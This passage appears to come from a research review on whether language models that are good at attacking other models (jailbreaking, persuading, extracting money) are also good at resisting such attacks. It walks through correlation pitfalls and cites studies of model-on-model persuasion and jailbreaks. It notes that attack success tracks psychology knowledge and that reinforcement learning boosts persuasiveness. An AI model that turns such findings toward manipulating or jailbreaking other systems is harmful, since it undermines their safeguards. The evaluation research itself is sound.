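A prompt can change a model's performance on one side without a similar change on the other. In one test, He and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a strategy guide that it had written after reviewing its own games. The guide lowered the model's rating on the majority side by 97 points, with a 95% interval from 26 to 173. Its rating on the minority side rose by 47 points, which could easily be chance.

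Older results from *Among Them* also show only partial agreement between the roles. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best impostor, was also an above-average crewmate, with 59 wins in 80 games, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best crewmate, with 64. GPT-4o won the fewest games overall, mainly because it did badly as a crewmate. Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family, so general ability doesn't always improve both skills the way the exam results suggest.

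### Persuading and resisting persuasion

Persuasion contests more closely resemble many attack-defence tests, because one model tries to change another's answer or behaviour. *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) put models through multi-turn conversations and separately measured how persuasive each model was and how easily others persuaded it. This gives the two scores per model needed to calculate a correlation.

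*AREG* (Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim) measured the correlation between attacking and defending skill in negotiations where one model tried to extract money and the other tried to keep it. The correlation was only 0.33, and defenders generally had the advantage. This is the clearest evidence against a close link between the two skills, but in a pool of ten models, a correlation of 0.33 would have a 95% interval from about −0.38 to 0.79. The tournament also used frontier models, which may have been too similar in general ability for that ability to have much effect.

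A correlation can also be low because one of the skills barely varies. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024), models tried to change one another's decisions in moral dilemmas. The models differed far more in how easily they were persuaded than in how persuasive they were. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B changed their decisions in almost half of the scenarios, while other models mostly kept theirs. If models are nearly equal in persuasiveness, small measurement errors can reorder them, and the observed correlation with resistance will be weak even if the true one is strong.

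### How missing self-matchups can reverse the sign

Someone with a cross-play matrix might simply correlate each model's average success as an attacker with its average success as a defender. The four-model example shows why this is risky:

| Model | Attack strength (α) | Defence strength (δ) | Average attack success | Average defence success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 3.30 | .500 | .921 |
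| Q | 1.10 | −1.10 | .450 | .200 |
| R | 0 | 0 | .345 | .333 |
| S | 1.10 | 1.10 | .583 | .667 |

Each model has two deviations, one from each column's mean. The correlation is the sum over all models of the product of these two deviations, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations.

For the true strengths, the arithmetic is easier in units of 1.10, the logarithm of 3. This doesn't affect the correlation.

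- The attack strengths are 0, 1, 0 and 1, with deviations of −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5.
- The defence strengths are 3, −1, 0 and 1, with deviations of 2.25, −1.75, −0.75 and 0.25.
- The products add up to −1.5, and the squared deviations add up to 1 and 8.75.
- The correlation is −1.5/√(1 × 8.75) = −0.51.

For the averages, the products of the deviations add up to 0.0584, and the squared deviations add up to 0.0297 and 0.3195. The correlation is 0.0584/√(0.0297 × 0.3195) = +0.60. The averages therefore make better attackers look like better defenders, although in this pool they tend to be worse ones.

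The missing self-matchups cause the reversal. Leaving them out makes strong defenders look like better attackers than they are, and strong attackers look like better defenders than they are. Both errors raise the correlation. Including the self-matchups changes it to −0.45, close to the true value.

The error shrinks as the pool grows. Suppose attack and defence are unrelated and equally variable, and success rates are roughly additive. With n models, leaving out self-matchups then creates a correlation of

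2k / (1 + k²), where k = 1/(n − 1).

That is 0.60 for four models, 0.22 for ten and 0.12 for eighteen. The puzzle duels also had no self-matchups, so a true correlation of about 0.77 could have appeared as 0.81. Even that adjustment may be too large, because ranking the proposers by the three additional solvers' average failure rates gave almost the same order as the duels (correlation 0.99). Panfilov and colleagues avoided this problem in their jailbreak study by having each attacker face the original version of itself.

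Fitting separate attack and defence strengths removes this bias if the additive model is right. It introduces a smaller one, because errors in a model's two estimated strengths tend to go in opposite directions. With n models and equally precise cells, these errors have a correlation of −1/(n − 1), which is −0.33 for four models and −0.11 for ten. When the data are noisy and the pool is small, the correlation between fitted attack and defence strengths can therefore be slightly lower than the true correlation.

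### Noise and small pools

Noise usually pulls a correlation towards zero. If errors in the two scores are unrelated, the expected result is approximately

observed correlation = true correlation × √(attack reliability × defence reliability).

Reliability is the correlation we would expect between the scores from two identical tournaments. If it is 0.60 for attack and 0.80 for defence, noise multiplies the true correlation between attack and defence ability by √(0.60 × 0.80), so a true correlation of 0.70 will look like 0.48. Dividing an observed correlation by the same square root corrects for noise on average, but when reliability is low the corrected figure can be far from the true value, or even greater than 1.

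Even with perfect scores, ten models give only ten points on the graph, so the correlation remains uncertain. The usual interval comes from Fisher's transformation:

1. For an observed correlation of 0.5, calculate ½ ln(1.5/0.5) = 0.549.
2. With ten models, the standard error on this scale is 1/√(10 − 3) = 0.378.
3. The 95% interval on this scale is 0.549 ± 0.741, or −0.192 to 1.290.
4. Converting back gives correlations from −0.19 to 0.86.

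Attack and defence could therefore be almost unrelated or very closely linked. With three models, the interval formula divides by zero and gives no result. The intervals also assume that the models are independent of each other, so resampling should treat each model family as a unit.

### Capability against safety training

General ability could help both attackers and defenders. An attacker has to follow instructions, plan over several turns and adjust after a failure. In the jailbreak study, an attempt counted as a failure if it didn't follow the required format, which would have hurt weaker models. A capable defender may be better at spotting what an attacker wants. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade.

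Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlated more strongly with the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, than with the science and engineering parts. They suggest that good attackers may rely on psychological insight, but note that the correlations don't prove it.

But training can improve one skill without generally improving the other. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to make even small models much more persuasive. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) reports that training models to resist persuasion made them less likely to adopt misinformation, while training them only to accept it made them more likely to. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that exam scores might not reflect a large gain in attack skill from specialised training.

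Safety training can also make a model less willing to attack, which lowers its attack score if refusals count as failures. A simple calculation shows how capability and safety training could combine. Suppose they are unrelated, and that

attack score = capability − safety training

defence score = capability + safety training.

Removing refusals leaves the attack score equal to capability. The correlation between attack and defence then depends on how much the models in the pool differ in capability:

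| Spread of capability relative to spread of safety training | Correlation with refusals counted as failures | Correlation with refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | −0.60 | 0.45 |
| Equal | 0 | 0.71 |
| Twice as large | 0.60 | 0.89 |

The figures are only illustrative, because refusals don't really subtract a fixed amount from attack strength. The same two causes can produce a positive correlation in a varied pool and a negative one among frontier models. Studies with different pools may therefore find different correlations even if they find the same causes of good attack and defence.

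### How to separate the two explanations

One approach is to ask whether better attackers are still better defenders when general ability is the same. The partial correlation estimates this. Let r_AD be the correlation between attack and defence, and let r_AC and r_DC be their correlations with a measure of capability. The partial correlation is

(r_AD − r_AC × r_DC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_DC²)).

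For the puzzle duels, we can use GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as the measure of capability. It has correlations of 0.82 with proposing and 0.83 with solving. The formula gives

(0.81 − 0.82 × 0.83) / √((1 − 0.82²)(1 − 0.83²)) = 0.41.

General ability seems to explain about half of the original 0.81. The remaining 0.41 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −0.11 to 0.75, and may include some general ability that GPQA Diamond doesn't measure. A round-robin would need about 48 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.4, far more than most include.

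Changing one thing at a time is more practical. Running the same model with low and high reasoning effort, as in the puzzle duels, shows whether extra reasoning improves both roles. Comparing a model before and after safety training would show how that training affects attack and defence. Each version should attack both with its refusals intact and with them removed. If safety training lowers the attack score only when refusals are intact, it has made the model more likely to refuse to attack. If it lowers both scores, the model has also lost some skill.
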